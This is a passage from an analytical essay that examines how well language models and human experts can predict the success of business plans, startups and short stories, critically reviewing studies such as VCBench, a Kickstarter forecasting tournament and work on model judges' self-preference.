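*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 people from a different and generally older group and got similar results. *Leading the Herd Astray* showed some of its 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the market as a whole did not simply follow the false ranking.

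Downloading a free song is very different from buying a book. The researchers also drew the songs from bands that paid for a premium web page and excluded any that were already popular, so the songs probably varied less in quality than the manuscripts a publisher receives. That would make luck look more important than it is in publishing. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention.

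Salganik and Watts recall that eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, and that MCA Records spent $2.2 million on a singer whose album sold 378 copies in its first three months. If success depends partly on who happens to buy first, as it did in Music Lab, such mistakes don't necessarily show poor judgment. The publishers may have judged the book's chances correctly, even though rejecting it lost them a fortune.

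### The best any judge of a document can do

*R*² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a set of predictions explains. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) derives its maximum from how much success varies among works of equal quality:

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - F, \qquad F = \frac{\text{variance in success among works of equal quality}}{\text{variance in success among all works}}$$

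*F* ranges from 0, where equally good works always do equally well and success can be predicted perfectly, to 1, where quality makes no difference and success can't be predicted.

A judge that sees only a document has to treat identical plans as equal in quality. Two founders could submit the same plan but differ in ability, savings and contacts, and their results would then differ for reasons that no reader could find in the text. The limit on how accurately a judge can predict success from a document is therefore no higher than the limit for someone who also knows the founder. In Nigeria, a short puzzle test taken by the founder predicted business survival better than the judges' scores for the whole plan.

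Nobody knows *F* for business plans or novels, because each one is tried on the market only once. Researchers can report how accurate the best predictions have been so far, but better data or methods might improve on them. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews the Fragile Families Challenge, a large collaborative attempt to predict how people's lives would turn out. The best models reached an *R*² of around 0.2 for several outcomes, hardly better than very simple models. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.45, or to putting about 65% of pairs in the right order.

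The next table converts correlations into the figures needed for the stopping rule. The calculation counts the top 9% of outcomes as successes, and assumes that scores and outcomes are normally distributed and that the judge rejects 80% of the failures.

| Correlation between verdicts and outcomes | Variation explained (*R*²) | Successes missed | Chance of success after a negative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
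| 0 | 0% | 80% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 42% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 0.84 | 71% | 8% | 0.9% |

On this scale, the Canadian experts' verdicts correlate with success at a little below 0.7 for 1989–1993 and roughly 0.3 for 1994–2001. For a founder who needs $20,000 to continue and would gain $300,000 from success, a negative verdict justifies stopping if the judge's correlation is at least slightly above 0.3. If she would gain $2 million, the correlation must be at least about 0.84. If luck and facts missing from the plan account for more than about 30% of the variation in outcomes, no judge that reads only the plan can reach 0.84.

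## Model and expert ratings of business plans compared

Three studies compare language models' ratings of business ideas with people's ratings of the same ideas. None measured whether a business later succeeded, so none gives the correlation with outcomes required for the stopping rule.

### Matching a panel of investors

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used plans from a business school's startup competition that gave its winners €85,000 in funding and prizes. The competition received 731 plans of about 1,500 words each over ten cycles, and the researchers kept the 138 that relied on text alone. Three to five venture capitalists and angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies) had already scored each plan on ten criteria.

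The researchers used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and prompted it to act as an experienced venture capitalist who had written a textbook on startup investing. The model listed each plan's pros and cons on the same ten criteria, picked out the two strongest and two weakest, and then scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. The researchers ran this three times per plan and averaged the scores.

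GPT-3.5's average scores correlated with the investors' at 0.52, so the two would put about two-thirds of pairs of plans in the same order. The correlation persisted for plans submitted after the model's training data ended, so the scores probably didn't just reflect training data about which startups had done well. A correlation doesn't measure whether one rater is more lenient than the other, so a founder who got 70% from GPT-3.5 could not tell whether investors would have given her 70% or 40%.

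The model's ratings matched the investors' most closely on the financials (0.57) and the team (0.46), and much less closely on the potential return on investment (0.25) and innovativeness (0.21). These figures are regression coefficients, which here are roughly comparable to correlations. The investors may have disagreed more among themselves on return and innovativeness, which would lower those two figures however well the model did.

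Csaszar and colleagues report that the model agreed with the investors more closely (0.51, on a measure similar to a correlation) than individual investors agreed with each other (0.25). This comparison flatters the model, because averaging several investors' scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. If single investors agree at ρ, the averages of two separate panels of *k* investors should agree at

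$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.25, two panels of four investors should correlate at 0.57, and a single investor should correlate with a panel of four others at about 0.38. So GPT-3.5 matched the panel better than one more investor probably would have, and nearly as well as a second panel of four. With only 138 plans, its true correlation with the panel could be from about 0.39 to 0.63.

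### Matching trained graders, and predicting deals

Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025) report a much higher figure in *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*. They collected subtitles for 600 pitches from *Shark Tank*, an American television show in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. Four GPT models graded the pitches on eight factors, such as market size, barriers to entry and the founder's experience. Maxwell had earlier derived these factors from the 37 attributes that the Canadian invention analysts used.

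The researchers trained three university students to use the framework, and the students graded 31 of the pitches. GPT-4.1-mini's total grades had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the students' average, and the other three models' correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. Katcharovski's revised version, a thesis also titled *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, gives 0.909 for the best model and only 0.465 for the average agreement between human graders.

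The correlation of 0.909 is suspiciously high. If three people graded the pitches, as in the first version, and agreed with each other at only 0.465, their average would still be quite noisy. Even a judge that perfectly captured what they had in common should correlate with that average at only about 0.85. Luck could explain the excess, since 31 pitches is a small sample and the figure is for the best of several models. The graders were also students applying a rubric, so the result shows that a model can apply the rubric much as they did, but not that experienced investors would give the same grades.

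The researchers then trained standard machine learning classifiers to predict whether a pitch got a deal, using the models' grades, the amount of money requested and the share of the company on offer. The best classifier was correct on 51 of 60 test pitches, or 85%. About 67% of all the pitches ended in a deal, so predicting a deal every time would have been about 67% accurate. The researchers tried many combinations of classifiers and factors, so the best result is probably somewhat too high. Two classifiers that used all eight factors were 75% and 78% accurate. The shows' results are also public, and the GPT models' training data may have included some of them.

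The 85% measures how well the system predicts the decisions of a few television investors. The study has no data on how the companies fared afterwards, and companies can fail after getting a deal or do well without one. Deals also depend on price, and the researchers noticed one that fell through because the entrepreneur had overvalued the company.

### Experts disagree about the same ideas

How closely a model can match experts depends on whether the experts agree with each other. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas. Language models had generated each idea from a patent in language technology, computer science or materials chemistry. The experts all had at least five years' experience in the field and scored the ideas using a written rubric with six criteria: specificity,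 technical feasibility, innovativeness, competitive advantage, need and market size.

The experts agreed little on exact scores. The researchers measured agreement on each criterion in each field with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Eight of the 18 values were negative, and the lowest was −0.40, for technical validity in computer science. Only innovativeness had a clearly positive alpha in all three fields, from 0.33 to 0.47. Some experts were stricter than others, especially about need and market size, and that difference alone lowers alpha.

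Hirota and colleagues also checked whether pairs of experts favoured the same ideas. They listed the ideas each expert had scored above that expert's own median. For each pair, they divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. The results ranged from 0.33 to 0.89, and the researchers conclude that experts agree better on which ideas are strong than on exact scores.

That is true, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about 0.33. The typical result was 0.47, which corresponds to two experts who each choose 50 ideas out of 100 and have 32 in common, compared with 25 by chance. (Ties make this a rough comparison, since many ideas get the same score on a four-point scale.)

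The researchers then tested three ways of setting up a model to predict an expert's score:

- **Rubric only.** The model gets the rubric and the idea, with no examples.
- **Pooled experts.** It also gets up to nine ideas with scores from other experts.
- **One expert's history.** It gets the same number of examples, all scored by the expert whose score it has to predict.

With the rubric alone, agreement was close to zero on many criteria. Pooled examples usually helped, and examples from the same expert usually helped more. The main tests used four versions of Qwen3, an openly available model. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, produced a similar pattern (the figures are again Krippendorff's alpha):

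| Criterion | Pooled experts | One expert's history |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 |

Models matched an expert's ratings best overall when they had seen that expert's own past scores, but the match was still poor on half of the criteria. In one example, an expert gave an idea for customising medical-records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. A model that had seen that expert's past scores also gave it 2, while a model that had seen other experts' scores gave it 4. The two models described the idea in much the same way but applied different standards for how new an idea must be to score highly.

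A founder who pastes her plan into an assistant is using the rubric-only setup at best. She is unlikely to get any particular expert's opinion, and these results give little reason to think that experts share a single opinion the model could reproduce.

### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

People easily mistake a model's agreement with judges for accuracy in predicting success. *Need a Business Plan?*, a Texas McCombs news story from Ketkar's university, quotes him as saying that the model was "better at predicting which plan was ultimately going to be successful". But the published evaluation compared GPT-3.5's ratings only with those of the competition's judges.

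Suppose those judges' scores correlated with later success at 0.1, roughly the level one might guess for the Nigerian judges. Put the model's score *M*, the judges' score *J* and the outcome *O* on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then split *M* and *O* into a part that follows *J* and a remainder that is unrelated to it:

$$M = 0.52\,J + 0.854\,e, \qquad O = 0.1\,J + 0.995\,u$$

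Here *e* is whatever drives the model's score apart from what it shares with the judges, and *u* is everything about success that the judges' scores miss. The correlation between the model's scores and success is then

$$r_{MO} = 0.52 \times 0.1 + 0.85 \times \text{corr}(e,u)$$

The agreement study gives no information about the correlation between *e* and *u*, which could in principle be anything from −1 to 1. The model's correlation with success could therefore be anywhere from −0.80 to 0.90.

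The extremes are very unlikely, since they would require the model's disagreements with the judges to correlate perfectly, positively or negatively, with everything the judges missed. But ordinary correlations also lead to different conclusions. If *e* and *u* are unrelated, the model's ratings are a noisy copy of the judges' ratings, and their correlation with success is 0.05, half that of the judges. If *e* and *u* correlate at 0.2, perhaps because the model's ratings reflect competitors that the judges overlooked, the model's correlation with success is 0.22 and it predicts success better than the judges do.

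The table applies the same calculation to other values. The correlations of 0.7 and 0.3 are roughly those of the Canadian experts in their earlier and later periods.

| Model's correlation with judges | Judges' correlation with success | Model's, if only a noisy copy | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.80 to 0.90 |
| 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.16 | −0.66 to 0.97 |
| 0.52 | 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.25 to 0.97 |
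| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.34 to 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.15 to 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.32 to 0.94 |

Agreement guarantees some accuracy only in the last row, where the model matches good judges very closely. Close agreement with poor judges is a bad sign because it limits how accurate the model can be. A model that correlates at 0.9 with judges who can barely predict success cannot correlate with success above 0.52.

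In the *Shark Tank* study, GPT-4.1-mini matched the students' grades better than GPT-4 did, but the best classifier built on GPT-4's grades was better at telling deals from refusals. Given one pitch that got a deal and one that did not, it rated the funded pitch as more likely to get a deal 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the best classifier built on GPT-4.1-mini's grades. This gap could be due to chance because there were only 60 test pitches.

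Models and investors can also agree because they respond to the same superficial qualities. In a separate experiment, Csaszar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the opening section of ten real business plans, which described the problem the startup wanted to solve, and had it write the rest. They then showed 250 people with investing experience either the original, with its spelling and grammar corrected, or the model's version. The investors rated the model's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and 0.29 higher when a startup accelerator had rejected the original. They also said they were more likely to invest in the model's versions. GPT-3.5 had no information about the founders or their product beyond the opening section. A model that rewarded the same features when judging plans would agree with these investors even if its ratings did not predict whether the company would succeed.

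Agreement with human judges is the right standard when a founder wants to know what the judges will think. If she is about to enter a competition like the one Csaszar and colleagues studied, a model whose ratings correlate with the judges' at 0.52 gives her a useful preview of their ratings. Such a model could also help organisers with a first sort of the entries. Katcharovski and Maxwell put the cost of a human assessment with their framework at about $1,400, against less than $1 for the automated version. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested forecasts of success instead, in a tournament of Kickstarter ventures.

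### Did anyone test the negative verdicts?

A founder deciding whether to quit needs to know how reliable a model's low scores are, which is hard to tell from an overall correlation. If the scores in the competition study were normally distributed, about a fifth of the plans in the model's lowest fifth would be in the investors' top half. This is only an estimate from the 0.52 correlation, because Csaszar and colleagues did not report results for low-scoring plans separately.

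Hirota and colleagues designed their scoring so that an expert who gave an idea only 1 or 2 out of 4 for specificity did not score it on anything else. Most of the criteria therefore have no scores for the vaguest ideas, which a judge would be most likely to reject.

The *Shark Tank* study comes closest to testing negative verdicts, although television producers had already chosen the pitches. The researchers asked GPT-4, without the framework, whether an investor should fund each of 31 startups, which is close to what a founder might ask. They compared its answers with those of a system that combined GPT-4's framework grades with a trained classifier. The counts below are derived from their published rates.

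| | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with framework and classifier | Always "deal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% | 77% | 58% |
| Refused pitches called "no deal" | 5 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Funded pitches called "no deal" | 5 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| "No deal" verdicts that matched the investors | 5 of 10 | 12 of 18 | no such verdicts |

GPT-4 alone was exactly as accurate as predicting "deal" for every pitch, and investors funded half of the pitches it rejected. Adding the framework and classifier made the system much better at recognising the pitches that investors refused, but investors still funded a third of the pitches it rejected. GPT-4 and the students had both given one of these funded pitches a total grade of 57 out of 80.

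## Model forecasts checked against what ventures went on to do

Most ventures with a known outcome appear in language models' training data, so a model can seem to foresee a company's success when it has only read about it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a working paper from February 2026, avoids this problem by using ventures whose outcomes nobody knew yet. Csaszar and colleagues had models, managers and investors rank 30 projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products not yet on sale. The best models ranked the projects much more accurately than the people did. Models have done less well in tests on startups, which take years to succeed or fail.

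### The Kickstarter tournament

The researchers chose live American technology projects that sought at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into a summary of about 500 words on the problem, the product, the risks and the team. The summaries left out the product's name, the money raised so far and backers' comments.

Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. In each comparison, the model wrote about 300 words of analysis and then predicted which project would raise more money. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins. The researchers deposited all the forecasts in a public archive before they knew the results.

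The human judges read the same summaries. A group of 346 managers, recruited online, split the 870 comparisons and made three each. Three investors each ranked all 30 projects on camera, working from paper and without AI. They were MBA students or recent graduates with backgrounds in fields such as venture capital and investment banking.

| Judge | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs ordered correctly |
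|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | not reported |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

These figures are rough because they cover only 30 projects. By a standard approximation, Gemini's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.86. Its lead over the managers is too large to explain by chance, but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also overstates the ability of the models, whose average score was only slightly above the best investor's.

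### Gadgets and apps

The paper lists every project's category and the amount it raised, which is enough to test a simpler forecast. Seventeen of the projects were apps, websites or other software, and 13 were physical products. Ranking every physical product above every software project, using no other information, gives a correlation of 0.63 with the funds raised, which is higher than that of any human judge or the average model.

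The researchers later repeated the test on 26 new projects, where the same rule gives a correlation of 0.58 and the best model reached 0.69. The new projects are a useful check on the rule because such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results.

Gemini probably knew more than this rule. In the first set, the rule is right about 192 of the 221 pairs that match a physical product with a software project. If Gemini did equally well on those, it must have ordered about 71% of the remaining pairs correctly to reach 79% overall. Still, much of the difference between the models and the managers may have come from knowing that people who browse Kickstarter pay for gadgets and ignore apps. That knowledge is useful, but it is about a category, so someone who asked about her own app would mostly learn that apps do badly on Kickstarter.

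### Finding the biggest successes

The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so an investor would care much more about finding the top few than about ordering the rest. Csaszar and colleagues therefore divided the total raised by each judge's top five picks by the total raised by the five most successful projects. Random picks would score 19% on average. Eleven of the models scored above 83%, as did the managers as a group. The three investors and the other eight models scored 50% or less.

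No judge scored in between because two projects, a ring-shaped controller for heavy keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the top five's money. Any judge with both in its top five scored at least 78%, and any judge that left one out could score at most 67%. The measure therefore depends mainly on whether a judge picked both. The managers did, although their overall ranking was not clearly better than a random one. Two products are too few to conclude much about any judge's ability to spot outliers.

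### Averaging, and choosing a model

Averaging the judges' rankings rarely helped. Combining Gemini with the best investor gave a correlation of 0.67, and combining the top three models gave about 0.69, both below Gemini's own 0.74. Only Gemini and GPT-5 mini together did better, at 0.77, and that improvement could easily be luck.

Csaszar and colleagues conclude that using the single best model beats averaging, but they only knew which model was best once the campaigns had closed. A user has to choose beforehand, which the tournament results suggest is hard. The two Claude models finished near the bottom of the models despite strong results on general benchmarks, and the smallest of three Gemma models beat the largest. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, explained about a third of the variation in performance between models. Scores on tests of general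 knowledge and programming explained much less.

The results were unstable when the test was repeated with 26 projects and no human judges. Gemini's score fell from 0.74 to 0.63. GPT-5 mini, second in the first round, fell from 0.71 to 0.49, below the gadget rule. Across all 19 models, performance in the two rounds correlated at 0.54. The researchers attribute the lower scores partly to a harder set of projects, since eight of the 26 raised less than $100 and many pairs were nearly tied.

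Asking one model repeatedly did not help much either. The researchers ran four models ten times each and pooled the answers. Three improved slightly, by 0.02 to 0.07, and the fourth dropped from 0.46 to 0.30. The reason is probably that repeated runs make mostly the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* runs correlate at ρ, they carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With ρ at 0.9, ten runs are worth about 1.1. (Different models can also share errors, and the rankings of most GPT-5 versions correlated with each other at 0.80 or more.)

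### What a campaign total does not measure

The outcome in the tournament was the money each campaign raised within a few weeks. That depends largely on how backers react to a product page, so it is closer to a measure of audience preference than of long-run business success. A campaign can raise $400,000 and then lose money on every unit, or never deliver. Csaszar and colleagues call the total "a meaningful but incomplete proxy for venture performance". They say researchers still need to test forecasts over longer periods and forecasts of results that depend on how well someone runs the company.

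The summaries also put every project in the same format and neutral prose, so clumsy writing or a boastful tone could not affect a model's judgment, though they could when a founder pastes in her own plan. Each project's rank came from 58 comparisons with rivals. The models never judged a project on its own or gave a probability, so the tournament cannot show whether a model is right when it writes "this will probably fail."

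### Picking founders by their careers

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts over a much longer period. It contains 9,000 anonymous profiles of people who founded startups, mostly in the United States between 2010 and 2018. Each profile gives the founder's degrees, previous jobs and earlier company sales, and the new company's industry. The profiles leave out the product and the plan, so the benchmark tests how well a model can judge a founder's career.

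The researchers counted 810 founders, or 9%, as successes because their companies had raised more than $500 million, or had been sold or gone public at a valuation above that amount. The failed founders' companies had raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then had no sale, public offering or substantial further funding within eight years. A company that sold for $50 million fits neither definition. If the researchers left such companies out, as the definitions imply, the benchmark lacks the cases that would be hardest to classify.

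Models get a score called F0.5, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives precision twice the weight:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

GPT-4o had the best score of the nine models in the paper, 25.1%. The score combines precision (29.1% of the founders it picked succeeded) and recall (it picked 16.2% of the founders who succeeded). The table shows five of the models. The share of founders each model picked can be estimated from its precision and recall.

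| Model | Founders it picked | Precision | Successes missed | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 29% | 84% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 17% | 41% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 54% | 96% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 13% | 31% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 59% | 97% | 11.8% |
| Picking everyone | 100% | 9% | 0% | 11.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 made few picks and more than half were right, but it scored barely higher than it would have by picking everyone. The score also ranks a model that misses 84% of successes as the best of the group, so the score is a better guide for investors than for founders.

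### Why "3.2 times the market" does not transfer

Chen and colleagues compare the models with investors. They estimate that 1.9% of startups in the real market succeed by their definition, compared with 5.6% of those backed by leading venture capital firms, or 2.9 times the market rate. GPT-4o's precision of 29.1% is 3.2 times the benchmark's 9% success rate, so they rank it above those firms. One of the researchers, Yigit Ihlamur, also works at Vela Partners, a venture capital firm.

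These multiples are on different scales. A perfect judge would beat a 9% base rate 11-fold, but would beat a 1.9% base rate 53-fold. The conversion has to start from the judge's error rates. GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successes and about 3.9% of the failures, and if both rates held in the real market, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.019 \times 0.162}{0.019 \times 0.162 + 0.981 \times 0.039} \approx 7.4\%$$

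This is 3.9 times the market rate, so the arithmetic alone favours the model, but it assumes that the error rates would hold, and they may not. The paper puts the market at about 45,000 startups, and a 1.9% success rate means roughly 855 of them succeed. The benchmark has 810 successes, so it seems to include nearly all the successful startups but less than a fifth of the others, and nobody knows how often GPT-4o would wrongly pick from the missing ones. Investors also face a different task, since they see only some startups and have to compete for the good ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against extrapolating the multiples.

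*Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) claims in its abstract about 13 times the real-world precision of the average venture fund. That figure appears to come from dividing a precision of 25.1% on the benchmark by the market's 1.9%. The divisor should have been the benchmark's own 9%, which gives 2.8.

The paper's main result comes from a random forest, a standard method that averages the answers of many simple decision trees. It was trained on 42 facts about each founder, such as the rank of their university and whether they had sold a company before. The forest scored 24.6%, almost the same as GPT-4o, and took under two minutes on a laptop. The comparison is not quite even, because the forest was trained on profiles labelled with the founders' outcomes. The test also covered only the public half of the profiles. As of May 2026, according to the paper, systems built on language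 models still dominated the benchmark's public leaderboard.

The format of the profiles may slightly lower language models' scores. Models usually read a prose version of each profile, which the benchmark's software generates from structured records. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) points out that the prose blurs details such as company size and omits empty fields, so a model isn't told when a founder has never taken a company public. Even so, if a few facts from a CV predict success about as well as GPT-4o does, the model's score is weak evidence of deeper judgment about founders.

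### When the model already knows the answer

VCBench also checked whether models could recognise the founders they were judging, which could give them an advantage. In an early test, the researchers hid founders' names but left in their employers, universities and dates, then asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, named 77% of them. DeepSeek-R1, without internet access, named 17% from its training data.

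Suppose a model recognises 17% of the successful founders, calls those people successes and calls everyone else a failure. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 17%, so its F0.5 score is 1.25 × 0.17 / (0.25 + 0.17), or 51%. That is twice GPT-4o's score, from a model with no ability to predict success. Even uncertain recognition helps, because the researchers found in small trials that models were about three times less likely to identify unsuccessful founders, which makes even faint familiarity with a name a sign of success.

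GPT-4o's score rose from 25.1% to 36.4% on the less anonymous profiles, and the score of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 20.9% to 39.6%. These profiles also contained more detail about each career, but Chen and colleagues suspect that more of the increase came from the models recognizing the people described.

The final version replaces employers and universities with general descriptions and gives lengths of time instead of dates. DeepSeek-R1 could then name only 1.3% of the successful founders. Even that rate could affect the results of the most precise models, because they make very few picks. Recognising 1.3% of 810 successes would give a model 10 or 11 correct answers, and DeepSeek-V3 had only about 24 correct answers in total. But the researchers reviewed some of the models' written reasoning and found no founder named in it.

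Anonymizing the profiles cannot remove general hindsight. The training data of a 2024 model includes text about which industries boomed in the 2010s, and each profile states the industry. An investor choosing between founders in 2012 did not know which industries would boom. Only forecasts made before the outcome, as in the Kickstarter tournament, rule out hindsight completely.

### Do models predict success too often?

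Wang and Ihlamur (2024) report in *SSFF* that language models without special tools consistently predict success too often. They attribute this mainly to the models' reliance on founders' claims about themselves. A later version, *Startup Success Forecasting Framework (SSFF)*, reports the same problem on a dataset in which 10% of startups succeeded.

Over-predicting success is especially harmful when successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 startups will succeed, and a model predicts success for 600, including 90 of those 100. Although it identifies nearly all the successes, 85% of its positive predictions are wrong. Its negative predictions would be fairly informative, since only 10 of the other 400 startups would succeed.

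Wang and Ihlamur describe models over-predicting success, but six of the nine models in VCBench picked founders less often than founders succeeded. GPT-4o, which Wang and Ihlamur also tested, picked 5% when 9% succeeded. The Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked far too many. Part of the explanation may be the material the models were given. A VCBench profile is a dry career record with no sales pitch, and the benchmark counts a founder as successful only if the company is worth at least $500 million. A business plan consists almost entirely of the founder's own claims, so over-prediction is probably the greater danger for someone who pastes one into a chat window.

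Their remedy is a larger system that combines language models with conventional statistical models trained on past startups, and looks up market information instead of relying on the founder's account. They report a relative improvement in accuracy of 31% over GPT-4o and 108% over GPT-4o mini.

*DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a structured debate in which GPT-5 mini gathers facts about a startup, writes arguments for and against investing, criticises them and keeps the strongest. The startup's score is the total quality of the surviving arguments for investing minus that of the surviving arguments against. An investor can set the cut-off at any score to keep the system from recommending too many startups.

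A cut-off only helps if the ranking is good, and DIALECTIC's ranking was no better than a random one. Bae and colleagues tested the system on 130 European startups that five venture funds had considered in 2021. A quarter of the startups later raised a further round of funding. The system's precision, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was 0.24, while a random ranking would score about 0.25. Bae and colleagues say that DIALECTIC matches the precision of human investors, but the funds had backed only six companies in the whole dataset. Two of those succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 4% to 78%. Two venture firms funded the research.

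*Analyze Like a Venture Capitalist* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRAGE-VC, a system that gives a language model selected evidence about a startup's investors and their connections. Its top five picks succeeded 22% more often than those of the best earlier methods. Some startups recorded as failures may yet succeed, so the system gives doubtful cases less weight in training. VCBench has a similar problem, because a company founded late in its period has had less time to reach $500 million.

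### Successes among the rejected

The success rate among founders a model rejected can be calculated from Chen and colleagues' precision and recall figures, though they do not report it. The rate was 8.7% for GPT-5 and 7.9% for GPT-4o, only slightly below the 9% for all founders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rejections were the most informative, with a success rate of 5.3%. Under the stopping rule, for a founder who needs another $20,000, a rejection by Gemini raises the break-even value of success only from $222,000 to about $375,000.

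A yes-or-no verdict does not separate near misses from hopeless cases, though. The Canadian invention experts' harshest grade was much more reliable than their doubtful one, and the ventures at the bottom of a model's ranking might likewise almost all fail. VCBench, DIALECTIC and the tournament paper do not report how the lowest-ranked tenth did. Eight of the models in the tournament paper left at least one of the two biggest successes out of their top five, but the paper does not give either product's rank on those models' lists.

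If the forecasts and the results follow a normal distribution, a judge with Gemini's correlation of 0.74 would place roughly 7% of the top fifth of projects in the bottom half of its ranking. At 0.63, Gemini's correlation in the second round, this miss rate would be roughly 13%. The top fifth of 30 projects is six, so either rate amounts to less than one project, and the tournament was far too small to measure it. Estimating a miss rate of 10% to within five percentage points would take about 140 successful projects, or about 700 projects in all.

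## Model ratings of fiction compared with readers and professionals

Model ratings of fiction are quicker to check than ratings of startups, because readers can say within minutes whether they liked a story. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum with 100 written by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and a language model judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who or what had written them. The people rated the two sets about equally, while the judge gave the model-written stories nearly perfect scores.

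The readers were 115 volunteers, nearly two-thirds of them graduates and 91% native Italian speakers. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model that had written none of the stories. The table shows average ratings for six of the 11 qualities.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
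| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

Readers' average ratings for the two sets of stories differed by more than chance on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and the model-written stories scored higher on both. Llama rated the model-written stories higher on all 11 qualities, and gave every one of them a 5 on six, including originality and overall creativity.

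Usefulness is the exception to the near-perfect scores, probably because of the test's design. The researchers defined usefulness as how well a story answers its writing prompt, but they gave Llama only the story. They also instructed it to give a 3 when it had too little evidence.

### Why model-written stories score higher

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score model-written text above human-written text that people rate as equally good. The name is slightly misleading here, since Llama was rating text written by other companies' models. Llama seems to have favoured a style that those models share.

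One clue is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The harder a story was for Llama to predict, the lower it tended to score on all 11 qualities, even novelty and originality. Part of this could reflect the gap between the human and model-written stories, if other models' prose is easier for Llama to predict than people's. But the pattern also appeared among the human stories alone. The readers also slightly preferred predictable prose, which is not necessarily worse.

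The readers may also have underestimated the difference between the sets. They could read every story in English or Italian, and those who chose Italian read a model's prose in both sets, because Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories.

Self-preference matters most to a novelist who asks an assistant to rewrite a chapter and then asks which version is better. A judge like Llama would probably choose the rewrite even if readers saw no difference. A publisher who uses a model to sort submissions faces the same risk, because the model could rank manuscripts written by a model above equally good ones written by people.

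### Scores too high to rank stories

A writer judging only her own work needs to know whether a model ranks human stories as readers do. On the 100 human stories, the agreement between Llama's rankings and the readers' (Kendall's tau) was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. A tau of 0.23 means that Llama and the readers put roughly 61% of story pairs in the same order.

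Some of this weakness comes from the ceiling effect, which occurs when most scores sit at the top of the scale and so cannot separate the works. Suppose Llama gave ten stories a 4 for creativity and the other 90 a 5, which would produce its average of 4.90. Suppose also that those ten really were the readers' ten least favourite. Only the 900 pairs that match a 4 with a 5 have an order at all, out of 4,950. The version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties is then

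$$\tau_b = \frac{900}{\sqrt{900 \times 4950}} \approx 0.43$$

if the readers' averages contain no ties. So even a judge that made no mistakes would look mediocre.

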